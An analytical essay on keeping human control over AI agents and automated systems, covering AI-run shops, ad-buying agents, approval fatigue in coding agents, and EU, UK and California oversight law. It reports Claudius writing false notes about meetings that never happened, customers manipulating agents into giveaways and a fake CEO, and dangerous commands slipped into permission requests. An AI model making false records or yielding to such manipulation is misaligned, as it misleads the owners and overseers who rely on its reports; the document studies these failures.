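Risk = 0.4 × (1 − codifiability) + 0.3 × irreversibility + 0.3 × criticality

Each component runs from 0 to 1. Codifiability is how fully the firm could write the knowledge down, irreversibility is how hard the knowledge would be to get back, and criticality is how much harm mistakes would do. If the score reaches 0.70, the firm keeps a person in the role. Separate scores cover other risks, including the risk that people couldn't take over manually if the system failed. The weights come from discussions within the lab, and the researchers applied the method to simplified job profiles, so they haven't shown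 that it can predict which firms will get into trouble.

The threshold looks too high, because by the time a role reaches it, the firm may have nobody left who can do the work. The researchers' own example of a senior role with five years of experience, expert judgement and serious consequences for errors scores only about 0.56, so it would pass this part of the test. They assume that the risk rises by 0.03 a year as AI takes over routine cases, so the same role would reach 0.71 after five years, and the firm would then reconsider.

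Fixed-asset accounting would probably get a low score for codifiability risk, since programmers had turned its rules into software. But those rules belonged to the software's maker, and the accountants couldn't use them once the firm gave up the software. Writing knowledge down protects a firm only if the firm keeps a copy that its own people can understand.

A simpler test is whether the firm would need a skill to judge the system's results or to replace the system. The accountants didn't need to calculate hundreds of depreciation schedules by hand, but they needed to know that the differences had to be allocated, to be able to work through a few cases themselves, and to tell managers what a new system must do. The garden shop can forget how to set a bid for each click, but it needs to know how to calculate its profit per customer and find customers without the platform.

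More than one person should have these skills. The accounting firm had relied on its key user to keep the others informed, and when that person resigned, the firm lost most of the knowledge it had deliberately preserved.

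## AI agents that run a shop or buy advertising

A firm can let an AI agent run a whole business instead of a single task, such as Zillow's house pricing or Klarna's customer service. In 2025 Anthropic let its AI model Claude run a snack shop in the company's San Francisco office. The shop lost money at first and later improved. Andon Labs, Anthropic's partner in that project, has let an agent run a street-level store with human employees since April 2026. The store was still losing money in September.

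### The office shop

Anthropic's *Project Vend* describes the first month or so of a shop run by an AI agent nicknamed Claudius, which at the time used the model Claude Sonnet 3.7. The shop was a small refrigerator with some baskets on top and an iPad for payment. Claudius was instructed to make a profit and not let its balance fall below zero. It chose the stock, set prices, decided when to reorder, and dealt with customers over the messaging service Slack.

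*Anthropic’s office launched an AI-run vending machine* (Lichtenberg, 2026) describes the premise as an agent running a business "entirely on its own, with no human input". That describes the aim better than the actual setup, in which Andon Labs staff restocked the fridge for an hourly fee and also acted as the wholesaler. The agent, Claudius, had no way of knowing that the wholesaler was Andon Labs, and its email tool couldn't reach anyone outside the experiment.

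Claudius was good at finding suppliers and refused orders for harmful items, but it was bad at making money. When a customer offered $100 for a six-pack of a Scottish soft drink that costs $15 online, Claudius said only that it would keep the request in mind. It sold tungsten cubes, a joke that had caught on in the office, for less than it paid for them. For a time it told customers to send payments to an account that didn't exist. It also gave a 25% discount to Anthropic employees, who were nearly all of its customers. When one of them pointed this out, Claudius said it would end the discount codes, but it was offering them again within days.

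On March 31, 2025, Claudius reported a conversation with an Andon Labs employee who didn't exist. It then claimed to have signed a contract in person at the home address of the Simpsons, the cartoon family, and the next morning it promised to deliver orders wearing a blue blazer. The episode ended after Claudius recorded in its notes a meeting with Anthropic's security team that never took place. For a business, the false note is more worrying than the promise, because an owner who wanted to know what the agent had been doing would probably start with its notes.

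Anthropic concluded that it would not hire Claudius, but thought better tools and instructions could fix many of the failures. It also suspected that training Claude to be a helpful assistant had made it too willing to give customers what they asked for.

### An AI manager and stricter procedures

Anthropic's follow-up, *Project Vend* (December 2025), reports a much better second phase. Claudius now ran on Claude Sonnet 4.0 and later 4.5. It could always see what it had paid for each item, look up prices in a web browser, and collect payment before ordering. Weeks with a loss largely disappeared, and the business expanded to New York and London. Anthropic still did not give Claudius access to a payment interface, so it had to check with a person before every purchase.

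Anthropic also gave Claudius a manager, a second AI agent called Seymour Cash, which set sales targets and had to approve financial decisions. Discounts fell by about 80% and giveaways by half. But Cash approved requests for lenient treatment of customers about eight times as often as it refused them, and it tripled refunds and doubled store credits. In one progress report, it made a $63.55 error when subtracting $2,649.20 from a target of $15,000. Some nights the two agents exchanged messages about "eternal transcendence" until morning. Anthropic thinks the shop may have become profitable despite Cash's management.

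Cash ran on the same model as Claudius and shared many of its weaknesses. When an employee proposed a contract to buy onions in January at a price fixed in advance, both agents were ready to go ahead. Another employee then told them that a 1958 American law bans such contracts. When a firm uses one copy of a model to review another, both are likely to miss some of the same problems.

Procedures seem to have helped more. Claudius now had to research the price and delivery date of a new product before quoting them. Its prices rose and its delivery estimates lengthened, but both became more realistic. Anthropic considers this one of its most effective changes but can't say how much the research requirement contributed, because the models, tools and other instructions also changed and employees had grown tired of haggling.

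The agents still did badly against people who set out to trick them. One employee persuaded Claudius, without evidence, that his whole department had voted on a name for the manager. Claudius ended up declaring another employee the elected chief executive, and the project's overseers had to take back control. Anthropic also let reporters at The Wall Street Journal test the setups from both phases in their newsroom. The machine there went bankrupt after the reporters talked it into giving away its entire stock, according to Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026).

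### A store with a lease and employees

Those results come from models that are now well out of date. In April 2026 Andon Labs opened Andon Market, a shop in San Francisco that sells books, candles, games and snacks. According to Observer's *Meet Luna, an A.I. Agent Managing a Brick-and-Mortar Store* (2026), the company signed a three-year lease at $7,500 a month and gave a Claude-based agent called Luna $100,000 and a corporate credit card. Luna chose the stock, prices, opening hours, supplier contracts and which two people to hire, according to Sources' *What happens when AI runs a store*. This gave Luna much more control than Claudius, which had needed a person for every purchase.

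Luna forecast a profit within three months, but the founders told KTVU this was unlikely (*New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco*). *On Running a Real Business*, an account written in Luna's name 13 days after the opening, was also upbeat. It reported growing revenue, deals with local artists and a book club.

After about five months, the $100,000 had shrunk to a little over $60,000, according to etailment's *KI-Agentin Luna* (2026). Andon Labs owed Anthropic about $20,000 for using Claude. The store had taken in about the same amount, or roughly $130 a day. Luna had calculated that the store needed about $500 a day to break even, according to bzh.life's *У Сан-Франциско запрацював магазин, яким керує штучний інтелект*, a Ukrainian summary of a Bloomberg report.

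The true loss is probably larger than the missing $40,000. Five months' rent ($37,500) and the AI bill ($20,000) add up to $57,500. Even if Luna had spent the $40,000 and all the revenue, only about $2,500 would be left for stock and two people's wages, so Andon Labs must be paying some of the costs from other funds.

Some of this loss may have little to do with AI, since the rent is high for a shop selling candles and books, and many new shops lose money in their first months. Nobody ran a similar store with a human manager for comparison. But Luna also made poor choices, ordering too many kinds of scented candle and charging $48 for a history of the atomic bomb that normally sells for $25.

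People also did more of the managing than Luna's job title suggests. The employees legally work for Andon Labs, whose staff handle personnel matters and sort out pay if Luna cancels a shift. Luna scheduled too few people for busy weekends until the team discussed it. etailment reports that Andon Labs had to step in several times because Luna didn't reliably follow labour law unless the employees watched out for it.

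In August, Luna dismissed an employee who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts. *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026) reports that Luna had forgotten the attendance policy it had written and that someone had to remind it. HRKatha (2026) describes the dismissal as Luna's recommendation and "not entirely autonomous". HRKatha also says the employee had received repeated warnings and extra training, but etailment reports that 27 late arrivals at the store led to no warning. They could both be right if the warnings began only after the reminder, or if some of the 27 late arrivals involved someone else.

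Lukas Petersson, one of the founders, likes how kindly Luna treats its staff, but he has said that more ruthless models made more money in tests. An owner who tells an agent only to maximise profit may therefore get one that treats staff less kindly.

Andon Labs opened a café in Stockholm on the same principle. Willison (2026) reports that its agent, Mona, ordered 120 eggs although the café has no stove, and 22.5 kg of canned tomatoes for fresh sandwiches. The baristas put Mona's odder purchases on a shelf they called the "Hall of Shame".

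These early results come from two businesses, and it is unclear from the reports which version of Claude was running the San Francisco store at each point. The results can't show how the strongest models of late 2026 would perform, but they suggest that the failures have changed since 2025. Nobody has reported Luna inventing a payment account, and its known mistakes are mostly ones an inexperienced human manager might make, such as setting bad prices, drawing up bad rotas and forgetting a policy.

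### Agents that buy advertising

The baristas could see the eggs. An agent that buys advertising makes mistakes that are much harder to notice.

Such an agent is a language model connected to an advertising account through the platform's programming interface, and whoever connects it decides what it may do. An agent with read-only access can report that one ad for garden benches costs less per sale than another, while one with permission to make changes can also create campaigns, rewrite ads, move budgets and pause whatever is doing badly. Unlike Advantage+, the agent works for the advertiser and can compare several platforms. But it can use only the settings each platform still offers, and it must rely on the platform's count of sales unless the advertiser gives it a better one.

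Advertisers can also buy space directly from a publisher, and both sides could use agents. Suppose the garden shop wants to advertise on a gardening magazine's website.

1. The shop's agent sends a brief: keen gardeners, during May, for up to $1,000 and no more than $10 per thousand views.
2. The magazine's agent checks what space is free and offers its newsletter at $12 and its article pages at $10.
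3. The shop's agent asks for a lower price, or compares the offer with those from other publishers.
4. A person on each side approves the deal, or the agents conclude it themselves within limits their owners have set.
5. The magazine runs the ads and reports the results, which the shop's agent uses for its next order.

The shop's limits stop its agent from spending $5,000, but not from making a poor deal. If the magazine would have accepted $8 per thousand views for the article pages and the agent agrees to $10, the shop gets 100,000 views for its $1,000 instead of 125,000. The deal is within both limits, and nobody at the shop learns that a better price was available. Claudius was easily persuaded by customers, which gives some reason to expect poor deals like this, although an agent built for negotiation may do better.

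Two agents need a common format for briefs, offers and orders before they can trade. Anthropic's Model Context Protocol, released in November 2024, is a general standard for connecting AI models to other software. The Ad Context Protocol, which a group of advertising technology companies launched in October 2025, builds on it to let agents find advertising space, order it and retrieve results. The following month IAB Tech Lab, the IAB's sister organisation for technical standards, published a draft framework for agents that take part in the split-second auctions for individual ad views. Each firm still has to decide what its agent may agree to without human approval.

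In the IAB's surveys, only about a fifth of large video advertisers were using agents, and interest in using them was lower for deals than for budgets. Trading between two agents is therefore probably still uncommon. The surveys don't show whether the agents earned their owners more money.

### Approval fatigue

The garden shop could require its agent to ask before every change. If the agent proposed 200 changes a day and each took 20 seconds to read properly, someone at the shop would spend more than an hour a day on approvals, nearly all of them for sensible changes. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the likely result, approval fatigue, in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve.

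The best figures on how often people approve an agent's actions come from programming. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, originally asked for permission before it ran a command or changed a file. Users approve 97% of these requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Careful users would do the same if 97% of the requests were fine, so the figure alone doesn't show carelessness. The same users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents, which suggests that they read plans more closely, though there is also more to disagree with in a plan.

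An experiment gives more direct evidence. Anthropic had a research company hire 1,053 professional testers for a coding study, and once in each session a plainly dangerous command replaced the text of a permission request. Only 143 testers refused it. Anthropic then ran the same commands through auto mode, which replaces the person with an automatic check. The table compares the results. The figures for the two smaller combinations are calculated from Anthropic's totals.

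| | Tester refused | Tester approved |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic check blocked | 137 | 800 |
| Automatic check allowed | 6 | 110 |

The automatic check caught 89.0% of the dangerous commands, and the testers caught 13.6%. If a tester had also reviewed everything, the two together would have caught 89.6%.

Fatigue explains only part of the testers' poor result. They refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. Even early on, they approved about five in six, either because they didn't read the requests or because they didn't recognise the danger. Asking for approval less often would address the decline, but testers would still approve most dangerous commands.

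The testers also worked in a test environment with none of their own code at risk, so they would presumably have been more careful at work. Anthropic has a commercial reason to favour auto mode, which lets Claude work for longer without interruption, and it hasn't published how often the check blocked harmless commands in the experiment. Still, the gap between 13.6% and 89% is too large for these factors to reverse.

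Many users had already found ways to avoid the requests for approval. A quarter of interactive sessions start in a mode that skips permission checks, and 62% of users have either used that mode or told Claude Code not to ask again about a type of command. These users might have checked more if Claude Code had asked less often.

Anthropic made auto mode the default for new sessions on most of its non-enterprise plans in August 2026, and in late October it announced the same change for most of its Claude apps. In auto mode, a check can block Claude's actions, and it returns control to the user after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session. In one case inside Anthropic, someone asked Claude to set up read-only access to billing, and the check stopped Claude when it tried to use a role with full administrative control. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems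 themselves.

### How supervision changes with experience

People also approve less as they get used to an agent. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that users with fewer than 50 Claude Code sessions let it run without any manual approval in about 20% of them. Among users with around 750 sessions the share was over 40%. This looks like complacency, but experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. (A turn is one stretch of work by the agent before it stops.)

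Anthropic interprets this as a change of method. New users approve each step, so they rarely need to interrupt. Experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong, a shift from a human in the loop to a human on the loop. This is plausible, especially given the experiment with the testers. If people catch only about one dangerous command in seven by approving each step, a user who watches the work as a whole instead may lose very little.

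But the interruptions are weaker evidence of watching than they first appear. The Decoder wrote of the same figures that experienced users "don't intervene much more often", which is fair, since the rise is four turns in a hundred. Some interruptions also replace refusals that the user would once have made at a permission request, so users may not be correcting the agent more overall. Across all users, 32% of interruptions were to supply missing technical context or a correction, while 17% were because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much. If the same proportions hold for experienced users, they correct or inform the agent in about three turns in a hundred.

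Experienced users may also give Claude harder tasks, which would need more intervention no matter how closely they watched. Claude Code required approval for each action by default when Anthropic collected this data, so some people probably changed that setting only because they had never liked it.

Interviews by Dissanayake and colleagues suggest that some people don't watch their agents work at all. One person described scrolling through YouTube while a coding agent worked, and another did something else and came back to inspect what the agent had built. In their experiment, frequent users of agents were no better than others at checking finished work. The experiment didn't test interrupting an agent partway through, but it counts against the idea that practice with agents makes someone a good supervisor.

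An agent can also stop on its own to ask a question. On complex tasks, Claude Code does this more often than people interrupt it, and more than twice as often as it does on the simplest tasks. Stopping to ask helps when the agent is unsure about the decisions it gets wrong. It would not have helped with the onion contract, because neither Claudius nor its manager treated the contract as doubtful.

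Anthropic cautions that programming is unusually easy to supervise, because people can test and compare code before they release it. Supervising an agent by stepping in when needed works less well for a shop or an advertising account. A programmer can run the agent's code and see it fail within minutes, but a garden shop would spend money on a bad campaign for days or weeks before anyone could tell from its sales that they should have stepped in.

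## What the law counts as human involvement

Under some laws, a firm's duties depend on whether a person's approval of an automated result counts as a human decision. Data protection law in the EU, the UK and California places extra duties on a firm that makes important decisions about people entirely by machine. The firm can avoid these duties if its staff are genuinely involved. The EU's AI Act instead requires human oversight of certain systems, and a firm can't escape the Act by adding a reviewer.

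### When a score is the decision

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data protection law, covers decisions based "solely" on automated processing that have legal or similarly significant effects on someone. The automatic refusal of an online loan application is one of the regulation's examples. A firm may make such a decision only if a contract with the person requires it, EU or national law authorises it, or the person has explicitly consented. The person can then ask for human intervention, give their own view and contest the result.

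The leading case on Article 22 is *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), decided by the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU). It is usually called SCHUFA, after a German company that scores how likely people are to repay their debts. A lender refused a woman a loan after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA. When she asked SCHUFA for the underlying data, it told her the score and outlined its method, but kept the details secret and said that its customers made the actual decisions.

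If that were right, nobody would have had to explain the refusal properly, because the lender that made the decision didn't know how SCHUFA had calculated the score, and SCHUFA would not count as having decided anything. The court closed this gap by ruling that calculating a score is itself an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it. SCHUFA therefore needed one of the three exceptions, and the German court that had referred the case seriously doubted that Germany's law on scoring provided one.

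A commentary on Verfassungsblog (2023), a blog on constitutional law, points out that the result depended on the German court's factual finding that banks refused almost every consumer whose score was too low. If a bank's staff refuse 990 of 1,000 applicants with low scores, the score probably counts as the decision, but if they refuse 600, it probably doesn't. The judgment sets no threshold between the two.

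This approach makes it harder for a firm to rely on a signature, because a court can look at how often staff depart from the score. But the refusal rate doesn't show how carefully they worked. If 990 applicants couldn't repay, careful staff would refuse 990 too. A firm's instructions to its staff may be better evidence. A European company that told case managers to stay within 1% of an algorithm's prediction, as naviHealth did with nursing home stays, would struggle to argue that the prediction was only advice.

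### What California and the UK require of a reviewer

California's rules apply to technology that replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making, which means that a business uses the output to make a decision without human involvement. Faegre Drinker's *CPPA Approves Regulations on Automated Decisionmaking Technology* quotes the three requirements for human involvement. The reviewer must know how to interpret and use the output, analyse it along with any other relevant information, and have the authority to make or change the decision based on that analysis.

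The table applies this test to people from earlier cases. California's rules did not govern any of them, so the table shows only what the test would detect.

| Reviewer | Can interpret the output | Analyses it with other information | Can change the decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zillow's analysts in 2021 | Partly | Yes | No, the addition to the price was fixed |
| Cigna's doctors | Yes | No, according to ProPublica | Yes |
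| naviHealth's case managers | Yes | Yes | No, a doctor decided |
| Recruiters in the hiring experiment | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The first three don't meet California's definition. Cigna's doctors fail because they didn't analyse the output, and the other two fail because they lacked the authority to change the decision. The recruiters meet it, although they made a good algorithm's results worse. A firm can therefore use the definition to identify nominal review, but not to determine whether genuine review improves its decisions.

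The regulations took effect on January 1, 2026, according to the California Privacy Protection Agency's *CCPA Updates, Cybersecurity Audits, Risk Assessments, Automated Decisionmaking Technology*. The duties on automated decisions start a year later, according to Mondaq's *CPPA Adopts ADMT, Cybersecurity and Risk Assessment Regulations*. From then on, businesses must notify people and offer them a choice when using the technology for major decisions about financial services, housing, school admissions, employment or healthcare.

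The National Law Review notes that a business with enough human involvement avoids all of these duties, which gives firms a reason to exaggerate how much their reviewers do. Suppose a company makes 100,000 such decisions a year. Reviewing each for five minutes would take more than 8,300 hours, the work of four or five full-time employees. Reviewing each for ten seconds would take about 280 hours. The company saves most of the cost if it can pass off ten-second reviews as five-minute ones, and a regulator would need records of review times or testimony from staff to tell the difference.

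UK firms now have less reason to claim that a person was involved in an automated decision, because the law has made full automation easier. On February 5, 2026, the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 in British law with four new articles. Erskine-Fox's *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world* describes this as a shift from a general prohibition with narrow exceptions to a more permissive system with safeguards. Extra restrictions remain for sensitive data. Otherwise, a firm can fully automate significant decisions about people if it informs them, lets them challenge the result and provides human intervention when they ask.

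These safeguards apply only when a decision lacks "meaningful human involvement". The law firm Travers Smith's *UK's data protection reforms take effect* interprets this as distinguishing a person who reviews the decision and has discretion to change it from one who rubber-stamps it. This test is similar to California's but less detailed. According to CMS's *UK data protection*, the UK regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), opened a consultation on draft guidance in March 2026, and a statutory code of practice is still to come. DLA Piper's *UK commencement of the data protection provisions* (2026) reports that the ICO has also indicated it may give priority to cases where firms fail to offer meaningful human intervention.

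### Oversight under the EU AI Act

The AI Act requires human oversight only for "high-risk" systems. Some of these are parts of regulated products, and the rest have uses that the Act lists in an annex, such as recruitment and personal credit scoring. According to the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), that list is exhaustive, and adding a human reviewer doesn't remove a system from it. Human involvement can help show that a system performs only a narrow or preparatory task, which may exempt the system unless it profiles people. A company also can't avoid the rules by splitting one decision between several modules or AI agents, which the guidelines treat as a single system.

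The current text, on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, requires the system's provider to make certain things possible for the people who oversee it. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, they must be able to:

- understand what the system can and can't do, and monitor it for faults and unexpected results
- remain aware of automation bias, which the Act mentions by name
- interpret the output correctly
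- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- interrupt the system with a stop button or something similar, so that it halts safely

This list goes further than the data protection tests, which concern a person's part in one decision and don't require anyone to be able to stop the system. But it is looser in another way, because for most systems Article 14 allows a person to be on the loop, watching and stepping in when necessary. (Identifying people remotely by their faces or other physical features is an exception, since two people must normally confirm each match.) A lender, which would have to comply with both laws, could meet Article 14 with a trained supervisor and a stop button while still making thousands of decisions that count as solely automated under the GDPR.

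Article 14 also doesn't require anyone to be able to do the work without the system. The Finnish accountants could presumably have overridden their software at any time, but by the end they wouldn't have known how to do the work themselves.

The firm that uses the system has separate duties. The European Commission's *Article 26* page states that the firm must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The firm must also keep the system's logs for at least six months and suspend use if it has reason to think the system presents a serious enough risk. Zillow's analysts would not have met the authority requirement, and Cigna's doctors, at 1.2 seconds a claim, arguably lacked support.

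The AI Act's provision on automation bias is less convincing. Parasuraman and Manzey concluded in their review that training and instructions don't prevent the bias, so a warning from the provider probably won't help much. Laux and Ruschemeier argue in *Automation bias in the AI Act* that the Act's focus on providers neglects design and context as causes of the bias, and that a duty to enable awareness is hard to enforce. An inspector who confirms that a screen displays a warning still can't easily check whether the person reading it remains aware of the bias. The employer may also cause the bias, for example by setting targets that reward over-reliance even after the software company has warned case managers about it.

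None of these high-risk duties apply yet. They were due in August 2026 for the listed uses and August 2027 for AI in regulated products, but an amendment that took effect in July 2026 postponed them. The new dates are December 2, 2027, for the listed uses and August 2, 2028, for AI in regulated products, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). The duties were delayed partly because there weren't enough technical standards to help firms show that they comply, according to the European Parliament's briefing *AI Act* (2025, last updated October 2026). The European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, and by October 2026 they had published only one of the standards, on quality management.

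### Which advertising is high-risk

The AI Act's high-risk list leaves out most automated advertising, such as systems that decide who sees an advertisement for a garden bench or how to divide a budget between Instagram and Facebook. However, it includes systems that place targeted job advertisements.

The European Commission's *Employment* page gives an example much like an ordinary social media campaign. An employer supplies criteria such as age and professional background, and the system selects which users see the vacancy. The Commission considers this high-risk because it affects who learns about the job. An advertisement that only presents the company as a good place to work is not on the high-risk list, even if a system optimises who sees it.

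The garden shop could therefore advertise a bench and a delivery job on the same platform, and only the job advertisement would involve a high-risk use. Braun and Schwartz's test in Detroit shows why the distinction makes sense. Women made up a larger share of the audience for one police job than for another, although the researchers had requested the same audience for both. Someone who doesn't see a job advertisement may miss out on a job and won't know to complain, while missing an advertisement for a bench does very little harm.

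It is less clear what oversight of such a system would involve. The system chooses viewers thousands of times a day, so nobody could review each choice. Since Article 14 requires only proportionate oversight, it might be enough for the employer to be able to set firm limits on the audience, see who was shown the advertisement and stop the advertisement. But Advantage+ treats most of an advertiser's audience settings as suggestions. If that remains true in December 2027, Meta may have to give employers firmer controls than it gives shops. The system's classification depends on the purpose its provider intends, and Meta could hardly argue that it doesn't intend the system for job advertisements when it already has separate settings for them.

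The data protection laws apply to ordinary advertising even less often. An advertisement for a bench rarely affects anyone as seriously as Article 22 requires. California's agency had planned to impose duties on businesses that profile consumers for behavioural advertising, which is chosen based on what people do online. It dropped those duties from the final rules after the state's governor urged it not to stifle the industry, according to Bloomberg Government's *California’s ADMT Regulations Reshape the AI Business Landscape*.

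### Who the rules protect

These laws protect the person an automated system makes a decision about, such as a borrower or a job applicant, and mainly impose duties on the business that delegates the decision. If Advantage+ wastes half the garden shop's budget, these laws don't entitle the shop to have a person at Meta reconsider the system's choices. They also wouldn't have helped Zillow, which lost money by paying homeowners too much.

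At Andon Labs' café in Stockholm, the agent Mona ordered 120 eggs for a kitchen without a stove. The high-risk rules don't cover that mistake, because the cost falls on the business. But the Commission's examples of high-risk systems include a retailer's scheduling system that ranks workers partly by punctuality and gives the highest-ranked the best shifts. If Mona assigned the baristas' shifts that way, the oversight rules would apply from December 2027.

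Businesses get some indirect protection. The provider of a system for scoring personal loans will have to build it so that the bank's staff can understand, override and stop it. The Commission's draft guidelines exclude systems that assess only companies, so a bank buying one of those has to negotiate for the same features.

A firm is also responsible for what its systems tell customers, whether or not an employee was involved. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), Jake Moffatt asked the airline's chatbot about reduced fares after his grandmother died. It told him he could buy a ticket and apply for the reduction within 90 days. The airline's actual policy, on a page the chatbot linked to, didn't allow applications after travel. Air Canada refused the refund and argued that it wasn't liable for what the chatbot told him.

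British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which hears small claims, rejected that argument. It treated the chatbot as part of the airline's website and saw no reason why Moffatt should have known that one part of the site was more reliable than another. It found that Air Canada had negligently misled him and awarded him about C$650 in damages.

The ruling doesn't bind other courts, and the sum was small. Its reasoning is fairly ordinary, though, since a company would also be responsible for a wrong answer on a printed leaflet. Air Canada was liable even though no employee had written the answer, and having an employee approve it first would hardly have helped. Whether a firm can recover its losses from its software supplier depends on their contract. Meta's advertising terms, for example, leave the risk with the customer.

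### Whether oversight rules excuse bad systems

The policy researcher Ben Green argues that oversight rules can do harm by making flawed systems look legitimate. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he reviewed 41 such policies and concluded that people mostly can't do what the policies expect of them. An agency can still adopt an algorithm it has good reason to distrust and answer objections by pointing to the official who is supposed to catch its mistakes.

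Green would require the agency to justify using the algorithm at all, provide evidence that the proposed oversight works, and then seek public approval. *The EU AI Act looks to implement human oversight*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, suggests a similar approach for the AI Act.

The experiments support Green's first point. In Anthropic's experiment, professional testers approved most of the plainly dangerous commands, so a law that relied on them would have offered little protection. Article 14 doesn't require this kind of evidence. A provider must enable people to override its system, but the article sets no standard for how many errors those people should catch.

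The AI Act doesn't rely on human oversight alone. High-risk systems must also meet requirements on accuracy, and Article 14, which covers oversight, is aimed particularly at risks that remain after a provider has met the other requirements. This helps only if those requirements work, and firms don't have to meet them before December 2027 either.

Green's evidence about routine oversight counts much less against human review after a complaint. A person who reconsiders a decision after a complaint is in a different position from one who approves hundreds in a row, because the complaint identifies a case that may be wrong and often brings new information. Medicare Advantage insurers, for example, reversed nearly all the nursing home denials that patients appealed. The GDPR and the new British rules both give people a right to this kind of review. However, it depends on people complaining, and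 most patients never appealed.

His alternative would also need some changes to work for businesses, because a bank has no voters to approve its software. A regulator could still require a bank to test whether its reviewers catch errors before relying on those reviewers, which seems the most useful part of his proposal.

### Blaming the nearest person

In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), Madeleine Clare Elish, an anthropologist who studies automation, compares the human operator of an automated system to the part of a car that crumples in a crash to protect the driver. She argues that when something goes wrong, the operator absorbs the blame and protects the technology and the company behind it, even if the operator had little control. Her examples include the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant and the 2009 crash of Air France Flight 447.

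A law that requires a firm to appoint an overseer could make this worse, because there would always be someone to blame. The best answer is that the laws place the duties on the firm. Air Canada, for example, had to pay Moffatt. Article 26 requires the employer to give overseers authority and support, so a company that blamed a reviewer who had no power to refuse would be admitting that it had broken the rule.

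That answer covers legal liability but not blame inside the company. Article 26 doesn't stop an employer from dismissing a reviewer over a mistake that the workload made almost inevitable. But some reviewers deserve part of the blame. Cigna's doctors had the training and authority to open a file, and if ProPublica's account is right, they signed without doing so. Elish's argument is strongest for people such as naviHealth's case managers, who faced angry families over decisions a doctor had made.

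A small business can end up in much the same position as her operators. Under Meta's new terms, a brand such as True Classic would apparently be responsible for an AI-generated picture of a grandmother that nobody at the company had seen. The laws on human involvement would not give the company a right to approve the picture first.

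## When the use of a tool becomes a loss of control

The data protection laws mostly concern a person's role in a single decision, but a firm also needs to know whether it is still in charge of the system as a whole. Under the working definition, a firm is in charge if it can see what the system does, judge the system by the firm's own standards, change or stop it in time, and operate without it. Philosophers and psychologists have proposed other tests, mainly for settings where lives or rights are at risk, and these tests show some gaps in the definition.

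### Reasons and responsibility

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, ask what it would take for people to control a weapon that selects its own targets. Having a person present isn't enough, since someone who presses a button whenever a light goes on is in the loop but influences almost nothing. A person also doesn't have to approve each act, because people can control a system from a distance and in advance. They propose two conditions, both of which a system must meet.

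The first, tracking, means that the system responds to the relevant human reasons and the facts that bear on them, so it would act differently if either were different. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven give the example of an image classifier that learned to tell wolves from huskies by detecting snow in the background. It gave the right answers as long as the wolves were in snow, but it would have labeled a husky in snow a wolf.

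The other condition, tracing, requires that at least one person who designs or uses the system understands both what it can do and that others may hold them responsible for its effects. This condition can fail even if everyone means well. For example, programmers may know a weapon's limits but assume that the commanders are responsible for it, while the commanders accept responsibility but overestimate the weapon.

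Both conditions apply fairly well to advertising. A system that optimizes for credited sales is like the wolf classifier, because it works for the advertiser only where credited sales and extra sales coincide. Responsibility is split in much the same way. Meta's engineers understand how the company's AI edits ads, but Meta's terms make the advertiser responsible for the edits.

However, the account allows a system to be under meaningful human control if it tracks the reasons of its designers or of lawmakers, even if it doesn't track those of the person using it. By that standard, Advantage+ may be under meaningful human control by Meta while the garden shop controls very little. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven wanted to prevent harms for which nobody is responsible. A business also has to find out whether it is the one in control, so the working definition is right to refer to the organisation's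 own measure.

### What a supervisor needs

Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, start from the purpose of oversight, which they take to be reducing risk. They argue that a supervisor needs four things:

- **Causal power:** the supervisor can do something that makes a real difference to the system or its effects.
- **Epistemic access:** the supervisor knows enough about the situation, including which action would help.
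- **Self-control:** the supervisor can choose an action and carry it out, which a bored or exhausted person may be unable to do.
- **Fitting intentions:** the supervisor wants to reduce the risk, as the role requires.

In the working definition, seeing and judging correspond to epistemic access, and changing or stopping corresponds to causal power. The definition leaves out self-control and fitting intentions. For example, a Cigna doctor who signed a denial without opening the patient's file could have learned the facts and had the power to refuse, but didn't look.

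A supervisor's job can give them the wrong intentions. Sterz and colleagues describe a personnel manager who must choose the best candidates and also prevent unfair rejections. These duties conflict if the only remedy for unfairness is to interview people who look weaker on paper. Accountability can also discourage overrides, because someone who must write a report after each one may accept an output they know is wrong.

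Sterz and colleagues include no equivalent of managing without the system. They describe one person on duty, who can stop a machine without being able to do its work, but an organisation has to keep operating after the machine is stopped.

Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) point out in *Keeping an Eye on AI* that a firm can divide oversight between staff who check single outputs, developers who watch for gradual changes, and compliance officers who enforce the rules. This is more realistic for a business than relying on one overseer, but it means that a firm can have every ability it needs and still be unable to combine them. At Zillow, the analysts recognised that offers were too high and the executives had the power to lower them. The analysts were in roughly the position that Gaube and colleagues warn creates an illusion of control, where people are responsible for preventing harm but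 have no power to do it.

### Five cases compared

The table applies the working definition to the organisations that used each system, not to their customers or patients.

| Organisation | See what the system does | Judge it by its own measure | Change or stop it in time | Manage without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta's advertisers | Partly, since customers may see altered ads first | Large ones can, with holdout tests | They can stop at once but change little | Not if most customers come from Meta |
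| Zillow in 2021 | Yes, analysts saw the high offers | Only months later, at resale | No, it had already agreed to buy thousands of homes | Yes, its website business continued |
| Cigna and UnitedHealth | Yes, doctors could open the files | Poorly, since few patients appealed | Yes, the companies set the rules and targets | Yes, but with many more reviewers |
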